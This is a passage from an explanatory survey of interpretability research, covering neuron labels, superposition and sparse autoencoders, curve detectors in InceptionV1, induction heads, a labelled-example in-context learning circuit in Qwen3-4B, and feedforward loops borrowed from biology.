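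A neuron's label can also depend on which texts are used to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Within one dataset, the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often shared an obvious theme, but the top sentences from a different dataset suggested an unrelated theme for the same neuron. They called this an interpretability illusion, and distinguished concepts that a neuron tracks within one dataset from those it tracks across all datasets. Someone who used only one dataset would have found a clear label without seeing any evidence that it was wrong.

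Researchers can reduce their dependence on a dataset by composing artificial inputs. But artificial phrases are often ungrammatical, as *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) notes, so a neuron may be responding to an oddity such as repetition rather than to the concept.

Feature labels have similar problems. In their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues put one feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The label is reasonable for this prompt, where the feature's response to "Michael Jordan" matters, but it would mislead anyone who used it on another text.

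Arithmetic is unusual because researchers can check a feature on every relevant input. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line. A feature that is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 appears as dots spaced ten apart. The plot completely describes a feature's behaviour on these sums, but it doesn't show what the feature does in ordinary text, where its role is much less clear. As the journal citation showed, the feature for 6 and 9 can be active with no plus sign in the text, and a person who saw only passages like that could easily label it a feature for bibliographies.

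A feature's connections can mislead too. Ameisen and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature's output pushes on every other feature, whatever the prompt. For a feature that makes the 18-layer model say the name of a game, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. With millions of features sharing the same channels, some pairs have a large weight between them even though they are never active together, so the weight never affects anything. To filter these out, they multiplied the weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how active i is when j is active:

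adjusted weight = V × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations. If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero, however large V is. After this adjustment, many more of the top connections made sense, including one with a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some connections with tiny raw weights also rose to the top, so the adjustment does more than remove noise.

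### The neuron for cats and cars

A well-known neuron that resisted a short label is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In addition to top examples, they used a technique that starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts an image to make a chosen neuron more active. This gives better evidence than top examples, since whatever appears in the image is there because it activates the neuron. For this neuron, the technique produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars.

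Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues saw such neurons as a major obstacle to tracing circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine separately. Studying only the neurons with clear meanings does not avoid the problem. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from networks and found that losing the easily interpretable ones hurt performance no more than losing the confusing ones.

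Olah and colleagues suggested that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which each feature is spread over many neurons to save space. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The neurons' activations define a point on a plane, so each concept can have its own direction, such as 0° for "dog", 72° for "apple" and 144° for "heart", with the other two at 216° and 288°. A later part of the network reads a concept by measuring how far the point lies in that concept's direction.

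If only "dog" is present, with strength 1, the reading for "dog" is 1 and the next highest reading is cos 72° = 0.31, which a threshold can remove. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, each has a reading of 1 + cos 144° = 0.19, but "apple", which is absent, has a reading of 2 cos 72° = 0.62, so the network would get the wrong answer. The scheme therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to label, since the first one is positive for three of the five concepts. Anthropic's researchers trained a small network that had to store 400 features with 30 neurons, which all but forced it to use something like this scheme.

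Polysemantic neurons are an observation, and superposition is only one possible explanation for them. A network might multiply two numbers using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

A network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)². For 3 × 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. A neuron that computes x + y responds when either number is large, so it could look as if it had two jobs, even though the network has enough room to represent its two inputs separately. A neuron might also track a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might find that a neuron for entropy responds to heat and to mixing gases, and conclude that it was polysemantic.

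### Sparse autoencoders and their gaps

If superposition is the cause, researchers need to undo the overlap before they can label anything. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding, and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations x at some point in the model and rewrites it as

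x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature in the dictionary, and each f says how active that feature is. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), which keeps most of the f's at zero. Raising λ gives a shorter description of each activation and a larger error.

A dictionary of features always leaves some of the network's activity unexplained. Researchers call this remainder "dark matter", and it appears in attribution graphs as error nodes. Larger dictionaries reduce it. When Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of features for the 18-layer model from 300,000 to 10 million, the error fell while the number of active features per token stayed about the same.

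But enlarging the dictionary also changes the features it already had. A small dictionary might have one feature for a broad concept, while a larger one splits the concept among several narrower features. This is called feature splitting. The three features for the word "Digital" in the acronym graph are the kind of result to expect from it, although they came from a transcoder. Neither dictionary is wrong, but someone looking for a concept's feature may find that no single feature covers it, and that the number of features depends on the dictionary's size.

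Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words beginning with S and another for the word "snake". The word should activate both, but training penalizes two active features more than one. Training may therefore build the initial S into the "snake" feature and leave the general feature inactive on that word. The general feature's top examples would all still begin with S, so its label would look right. But if an experimenter switched off the general feature, the model would still have the information that "snake" begins with S.

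Nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka sparse autoencoders after the Russian dolls, are meant to keep broad and narrow features side by side. Training requires the first features in the list, perhaps the first thousand, to approximate the activity on their own, and requires the same of a longer stretch of the list and of the whole list. The early features have to stay broad because, when they are used alone, there is no "snake" feature to fill a gap in the S feature. Later features can add detail. The extra requirements make it harder for the full dictionary to minimise its error, and someone still has to decide how many levels to use and how large each should be.

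Readable features may not even show that a method has found anything real. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing any explanation against explicit alternatives. A sensible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence unless the method gives clearly worse results on an untrained network.

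### The case that neurons were readable all along

Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now thinks that it and later work misread the evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a single circuit in InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. For the explanation to hold, later neurons must recover the car feature from those dog neurons. Cammarata reports that none do, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. If Cammarata is right, an influential explanation rested, at least for image models, on one misread example.

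Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers on faults in its design, made worse by weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. If networks combine unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is the strongest part of the argument because the two explanations predict different results here.

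For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so the audits count the two signs, or "poles", separately.

| What the neuron pole does | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
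| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

These shares depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job if the threshold is high but gains related jobs as the threshold drops. The shares also depend on the auditing tool. Some of this neuron's activity looked unrelated to ships because the tool considered only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata regards the 90% as a rough indication, and included it partly because early readers wanted a number.

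Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain why a neuron's functions are related. On this account, a neuron acquires new functions during training that branch off from earlier ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary. The account is plausible, but a chain of small steps could connect almost any two things, so it needs support from records of how neurons change during training. Cammarata says that it has held up in every case he has watched. Even if this history explains why the neuron also responds to "do it yourself", a label such as "the letters iy" is incomplete because it leaves that response out.

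Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar view by looking at how neurons affect the output. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Its contribution therefore always points in the same direction, or in the opposite direction if the activation is negative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

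Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, since a neuron can do that without contributing unrelated concepts at the same time. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented related concepts.

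### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire provide the technical evidence for the essay's view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations. If this is generally true, a label that fits only the strongest activations covers most of what the neuron does, and the part it misses matters less than the BERT study suggested.

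Tigges and colleagues also sorted each neuron's strong activations into "modes", according to which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and they describe one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Someone who reads only the top examples could easily miss a mode like that.

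They then had AI agents write descriptions and tested them in three ways:

- A model used the description to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In the range of strong activations, a simulation based on the description recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that it could have recovered.
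- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "American states" would probably distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones, but it would not distinguish them from passages about Utah. The simulation is a harder test because it has to predict the activity on each token. On that test, the descriptions lost about a quarter of the recoverable effect even in the range where they work best. Writing new text is a good test of what activates a neuron most strongly, but like the top examples, it doesn't show weaker or rarer causes.

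In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts these results came from. People want to look inside models partly to anticipate surprising behaviour, so the relevant texts include gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around its safety training. A neuron could have one clear role on ordinary text and another on these texts, as the BERT neurons did when the dataset changed. testingthewaters also suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

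In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, another critic, inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed went up.

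| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective partly because the tokens are sorted. In two such models, neurons responded to a narrow range of tokens, but they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own routing. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and has not yet published a planned test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

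These counts show why a model's behaviour might be hard to explain even if its individual neurons are readable. Switching to learned features may not shorten the explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly from neurons. If this holds widely, the main advantage of a learned dictionary would be clearer labels, which researchers would have to weigh against its dark matter.

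Superposition may also occur mainly outside the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the neuron layers than there are neurons, whereas superposition should produce more. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while sparse autoencoders remain useful for the activity that passes between layers.

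In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A short label can be good enough to find a useful neuron, even when that neuron carries only part of what the model represents about harm. Labels alone would not explain the model's response to a harmful request, because even a correct label for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons involved would not describe how they work together.

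## Recurring patterns: curve detectors in image models and induction heads in language models

A model uses too many neurons and connections on a token for anyone to read a separate account of each. But if the same arrangement of parts occurs in many places, a researcher can explain it once and then list the places, which could make the explanation much shorter. The researcher still has to check each place, because parts with the same arrangement may do different things.

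### Motifs, large-scale structure and universality

A motif is a pattern of connections that recurs in many places within a network. Olah and colleagues borrowed the word from biologists, who use it for small patterns in networks of genes or nerve cells. In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the neuroscientist Liqun Luo compares neurons to letters and circuit motifs to the words they spell.

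*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes motifs from large-scale structure and from universality. Large-scale structure is a property of a big part of one network, such as a region where most neurons deal with the same kind of thing. Universality means that the same feature or circuit appears in different networks. In a hospital, a lamp wired to its own switch in each room would be a motif, and having all the operating theatres on one floor would be large-scale structure. If every hospital had a backup generator, that would be universality.

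One motif in the image classifier InceptionV1 is "unioning over cases". The network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate, mirrored pathways. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and later neurons respond to a head facing either way. Olah reports in the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that deleting the detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals that faced right. The two-pathway description is incomplete because some parts of a head also influence the later neurons without passing through either pathway.

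### Curve detectors at four levels

The most thoroughly studied motif in InceptionV1 involves ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them. Their paper, *Curve Detectors*, and its companion articles describe the motif at the level of weights, a single neuron, a family of neurons and a region of the network.

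A curve detector takes input from a 5 × 5 grid of positions in the previous layer, so 25 weights connect it to each earlier neuron. Some of those earlier neurons are simpler curve detectors. When the earlier and later detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve across the grid, with zero or slightly negative weights around it. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence of short pieces of curve, each running in the right direction, along a longer curve. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve.

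Even this account is simplified. The network makes these connections in two steps, but Olah and colleagues multiplied the steps together into a single grid, ignoring a rule between them that sets negative values to zero. They also found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

The description of a single neuron is a label, such as "curves at this angle". Cammarata and colleagues tested the label for one neuron by sorting more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The images that activated it most strongly were reliably curves. But the neuron is active on about 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see.

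To judge how much the weak cases matter, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each level of activity by how often it occurs, which roughly measures that level's contribution to the neuron's total output. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors. When they visualised which earlier neurons had caused the weak activations, they could often make out faint curves that the labelling had missed. Their explanation is plausible, but this evidence relies on the network's own curve-related features to decide whether a picture contains a curve.

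Researchers used drawn images to vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings activated the curve detector neuron as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Brightness and colour made little difference, but tiny changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the activity dramatically, which a person who knew only the label "curve detector" would not expect.

The ten neurons in the family are roughly rotated copies of one another. As a researcher rotates a picture of a curve, one neuron gradually stops responding and the next one starts. Olah and colleagues call this motif equivariance, and it shortens the explanation. If ten early detectors and ten later ones were evenly spaced around the circle, connecting each early detector to each later one would take 100 grids of 25 weights, or 2,500 numbers. But if rotating both detectors rotates the grid between them, only the angle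 between the two matters, and ten grids, or 250 numbers, are enough.

The real family is less regular. Its coverage has two large gaps and some smaller ones, and neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help to fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors in the gaps that were not apparent from individual neurons. The description of the family was therefore incomplete, but researchers could use it to decide where to look, because a family that covers most angles ought to cover the others too.

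Curve detectors belong to larger regions. InceptionV1 has layers divided into parallel branches, and in the layer after mixed3b many of the curve neurons sit in one branch that seems to specialise in three-dimensional shapes. One of them responds to curves that face upwards and, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. Pictures that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" is a better label than "curve". Knowing the region makes this neuron easier to understand. Olah summarises evidence that similar neurons gather in the same branch in other networks, although the pattern does not hold in later layers. A small experiment on a network without branches found similar groupings based on how strongly neurons connect.

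Curve detectors also look universal, at least among image models. Olah and colleagues show them in four networks with different designs and report seeing them in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They call this evidence anecdotal. Similar activity in two networks' neurons doesn't establish that they detect the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active on the same pictures. A stronger test would also check that the weights connecting the features match.

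### Writing the weights by hand

If researchers understand how a network detects curves, they should be able to build a curve detector without training one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this with a small Python program that filled in about 50,000 weights of an empty network, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. The program followed the steps they had found in InceptionV1 and did not copy the trained values. In these steps, edges combine into lines, and lines and small curves combine into larger curves, with rotated copies at each step.

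They then tested both networks on drawings of curves with a range of radii and angles. The handwritten neurons responded much as InceptionV1's did, but were less robust to variations in colour and texture, which have little effect on InceptionV1's neurons.

This is stronger evidence than most explanations have, since a mistake at an early step would have spoiled everything built on it. It shows that the method the researchers describe is enough to detect drawn curves. InceptionV1 may also do something else, and the trouble with colour and texture shows that the handwritten version omits part of what the original does. Replacing InceptionV1's original neurons with the handwritten ones would be a stricter test, because later layers might depend on details that drawings of curves do not reveal.

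### Why motifs need well-understood circuits

Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits. In a later essay, Olah gave the reason that a large language model may have far too many features for anyone to study each one. People can understand a large database without reading every entry because they know how it is organised, and families of features might organise a network in the same way. A family can also vary by something more abstract than an angle. Anthropic's researchers found neurons in language models that respond to a particular token in a particular language, so the token and the language together identify each neuron's place in its family.

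In both texts, the search for motifs comes after researchers understand a solid base of circuits. Olah's reason is that it is easy to find evidence for a plausible guess about a network even when the guess is wrong. Suppose a researcher expects an image classifier to detect dog heads, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to find them in the activity of one layer. The probe may succeed even if the layer detects only snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog head very well. The researcher would then report a dog-head detector one layer too early, a mistake that tracing the weights would reveal.

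Olah does not expect researchers to work at the level of weights forever. Mathematicians rarely reason directly from axioms, but they can return to them to check a disputed proof. A lower-level theory can also explain when a higher-level rule will fail. For example, the ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and a theory of molecules predicts when that will happen.

The history of the field supports this caution. The 2020 list of motifs included superposition, but if Cammarata is right about the car and dog neurons, its inclusion was based on a circuit that nobody had traced far enough. Researchers had also covered only part of InceptionV1. According to Olah's slides, they understood about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons well, though they had covered around 80% of the early layers.

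Searching for motifs automatically is difficult too. Biologists count patterns in networks where each part connects to only a few others. In a neural network, most neurons in one layer connect to most neurons in the next, so a diagram that ignores the sizes of the weights would show almost every pattern everywhere. Deng and Jin avoid this problem in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* by connecting only features that tend to be active together. They use tools from neuroscience to look for communities and hubs among 16,384 features in each neuron layer of two small Gemma 3 models. But features that are active together may not influence each other, so a community found this way is not necessarily a circuit.

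### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

The best-known motif in language models is the induction head, together with the earlier head that it depends on. An induction head's basic function is to continue a sequence that has occurred before. In the text "blue seven fork blue", the words are unrelated, but the model can predict "seven" next because it followed "blue" the first time. Four induction heads help GPT-2 small detect the repeated name in the sentences about Mary and John.

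1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the word before it and copies that word's identity. The activity at "seven" now includes the information "follows blue", and the activity at "fork" includes "follows seven".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current word, the second "blue", with this information at every earlier word. Only "seven" matches.
3. The head attends to "seven" and copies it to the output, which raises the score of "seven" as the next word.

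An attention head converts its match scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight on word j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

where sⱼ is the score of word j. If "seven" has a score of 5 and the other three words have scores of 0, the weight on "seven" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 3) = 0.98. If the last word were "green", nothing would match, but the weights would still have to add up to 1. In practice, heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text when they have nothing to copy. Researchers call this token the attention sink.

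The mechanism needs at least two attention layers. With only one, the activity at "seven" would contain no information about the word before it, so a head could not identify "seven" as the word that followed "blue".

### The case that induction explains in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts, without changing its weights. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic argued that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

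Much of the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning came from watching models train. Early in training, every model with more than one layer had a short period when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. This period appears as a bump in the loss curve, which one-layer models lacked. When the researchers altered the design so that a single layer could combine information about neighbouring words, one-layer models improved sharply too. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

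Literal copying could hardly explain how a model translates a sentence or picks up a new task, so the researchers proposed that some heads copy more loosely, needing only a resemblance between the earlier text and the current text. If A* is similar to A, and B* followed A*, the head predicts something similar to B* after A. They found heads in larger models that copied literal repeats and also matched words across languages.

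"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence as preliminary and indirect. The evidence is strongest for small models made only of attention layers, where the researchers could remove heads and measure the effect. In large models, they mostly showed that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts later tokens, such as the 500th, than earlier ones. Predictions can improve simply because names and phrases recur, and literal copying helps with those repetitions. Following a new task from a few examples is a narrower ability and might depend on other heads.

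To continue the list of opposites "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model should answer "dry", which appears nowhere in the prompt. An induction head that copied from the prompt could offer only a word already there, such as "cold" or "short". According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues showed in 2023 that a handful of heads carry a compact description of the task, called a function vector, to the point where the model must answer. Researchers can extract this vector from prompts that contain examples and add it to the model's activity on a prompt that has none, which often makes the model perform the task. Function-vector heads thus specify which operation to apply to the new word, which copying does not do.

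### A circuit for labelled examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* traces how induction works together with other parts on one kind of task. The prompt lists up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label. Complaints might have the label "bar" and compliments the label "foo". The model then has to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 attention heads, the circuit works roughly as follows:

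1. About 20 "writer" heads copy the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", to the label that follows it.
2. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If one has, other heads pass on a signal that opens a gate.
3. Two heads work out the class of the new sentence.
4. About 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose sentences had the same class, and copy them.
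5. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of the label that the model saw most recently.
6. Heads in the last six layers turn much of the result into scores for the possible answers.

The readers are induction heads that match a class instead of a particular word, as the 2022 hypothesis proposed. A plain induction head would have neither the gate nor the brakes. When no label repeats, the gate closes and the readers put most of their attention on the first token. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example of each class, and 96% of the time with six examples of each. The brakes correct the readers' bias toward recent labels.

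The researchers checked that each label holds both its own identity and the class of its sentence by changing the two separately. Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt affected the answer mainly by changing what the readers copy. Replacing an example sentence with one from the other class affected it mainly by changing what the readers match. Replacing the sentence with one from the same class made almost no difference.

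The researchers compared the groups of heads with random groups of the same size from the same layers. They chose each group using one set of prompts and tested it on another. The table shows how removing a group changed the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

| Model | Heads removed | Change in margin | Change for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
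| Qwen3-4B | 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 readers | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 brakes | +1.90 | +0.12 |

In Qwen, removing the reader heads roughly halves the odds of the right label over the wrong one, and removing the brake heads quadruples them. Removing random heads has little effect, so the named groups matter for this task. However, removing six of the writer heads has no more effect than removing six random heads, so the evidence for writers is about what the whole group carries, not about any short list of heads.

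No single reader is necessary either. The most important one changes the margin by only 0.09, and no head contributes more than 0.2 directly to the answer. To test their suspicion that the model needs many readers only because each is weak, the researchers removed 17 of the 20 readers and quadrupled the output of the other three. The model recovered only part of what it had lost, so the 17 must have carried information that the three lacked.

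By comparing against random groups of heads, the researchers also found a fault in one of their tests. The test kept only the named heads and replaced the other heads' output at the final position with an average. When the average was taken over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. These averages were so unlike the model's normal activity on the task that the later layers stopped working properly whichever heads were kept. When the researchers used values from similar prompts instead, the test could distinguish the groups.

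| Heads kept in Qwen3-4B | Change in margin, symbol labels | Change in margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 named heads | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| 189 named heads | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| 189 random heads | −0.64 | −0.98 |
| No heads | −0.69 | −0.95 |

The intact model's margin was 0.55 for symbols and 1.14 for rare words. The larger circuit's 189 heads include 110 that the researchers added after finding that they matter when the labels are meaningful words. On symbols and rare words, the larger circuit is less faithful than the smaller one. It overshoots the intact model's margin by 0.89 on symbols and 1.26 on rare words, while the smaller circuit falls short by 0.28 and 0.47. Many of the late-layer heads that the larger circuit leaves out reduce the margin.

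The researchers call the 189-head circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads there does not reduce the margin. But a circuit that omits heads that lower the margin leaves out something the model uses. The test also replaced heads only at the final position. Earlier positions ran normally, including the steps that store a class at each label, so the scores measure how the model uses the stored information, not how it stores it.

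The 189-head circuit fits better when the labels are words with relevant meanings, such as "animal" and "food". The researchers ran each prompt with the natural labels and again with the two labels exchanged. If R is the part of the margin that follows the examples and P is the part that follows the words' meanings, then

natural margin = R + P

exchanged margin = R − P

In Qwen, R was 2.87 and P was 2.52, so the margin fell from about 5.4 (R + P) to 0.35 (R − P) when the labels contradicted their meanings. The circuit kept all but 0.16 of R, while random heads kept none of it. P depends largely on neurons and other parts outside the circuit, so someone who knew only the circuit would expect the model to follow the examples equally well whatever the labels meant.

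Some of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected at most ten more heads in the late layers to matter for word labels, but found 37. A formula for how strongly the readers attend to matching labels also worked for prompts with twelve examples, but not for prompts with eighteen. The explanation covers a two-way choice between labels for short sentences, and the list of opposites would need a different explanation.

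### Feedforward loops and default circuits

Biologists have studied motifs for longer and define them more strictly. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* defines them as small patterns that occur far more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. One of the best known is the feedforward loop, in which A influences B, B influences C, and A also influences C directly. The loop is coherent if both paths push C the same way and incoherent if they oppose each other. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (2020) counted 3,847 feedforward loops in 132 models of gene networks.

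In some gene networks, the coherent loop filters out brief signals. Suppose C needs both A and B, and B switches on only after A has been active for three minutes. A two-minute signal from A never activates C. A signal longer than three minutes does, and C switches off as soon as A stops. But *Using graph concepts to understand the organization of complex systems* notes that the same three connections can also speed up a response, delay it or produce a pulse. The table shows some simple cases, assuming that B also stays on for three minutes after A stops.

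| Rule for C | A is on for 2 minutes | A is on for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | C stays off | C is on from minute 3 to minute 10 |
| Needs either A or B | C is on from minute 0 to minute 2 | C is on from minute 0 to minute 13 |
| Needs A, and B blocks it | C is on from minute 0 to minute 2 | C is on from minute 0 to minute 3 |

The top two rows have the same connections with the same signs. They differ only in how C combines its inputs, which a diagram of arrows does not show. That difference determines whether the circuit filters out a brief signal or passes it on and prolongs long ones.

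A motif can also be common in a network but irrelevant to most of its parts. *Node-Specific Triad Pattern Mining for Complex-Network Analysis* (2014) looked at feedforward loops in the gene networks of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*. A few genes accounted for most of the excess loops, and for most genes the pattern seemed to play no role. Loops also overlap, so what one loop does may depend on its neighbours. The study of 132 gene models found 85,284 clusters of overlapping loops, about 22 for every loop.

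Lindsey and colleagues use a classification by the biologist Uri Alon to identify coherent feedforward loops in Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs. The two routes from "Texas" to "Austin" in the Dallas graph form one such loop. These loops only partly resemble those in gene networks. An attribution graph describes a single pass through the model's layers, so the loop has no brief signals to separate from lasting ones. Both routes add to the score of "Austin", and blocking one would leave the other's contribution in place, whereas a gene that needs both inputs would switch off if it lost one.

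Feedforward loops also form easily in a language model, because information flows from earlier layers to later ones and features can influence any later layer directly. If three features in different layers are all connected to one another, they must form a feedforward loop. Cross-layer transcoders make the direct connections more prominent. To show that the loops are a motif in the biologists' sense, researchers would have to compare a graph with random graphs that have the same order of layers and a similar number of connections.

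Default circuits also recur in Haiku. In these circuits, a general cue activates a response and more specific evidence suppresses it. For example, the assistant's side of a conversation activates the "can't answer" features by default. Similarly, features for names in general activate "unknown name" features unless the name is familiar. The gate in Qwen has a comparable function, since the readers copy nothing useful until a repeated label opens it. But the gate works by moving attention away from the first token, so different mechanisms can produce a similar default.

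Training also affects whether such a default develops. The researchers who found Qwen's gate trained small models on an artificial version of the labelling task. None of the six models developed a gate when labels that appeared only once were as reliable as repeated ones, but when labels that appeared only once were unreliable, all four models that learned the task developed one.

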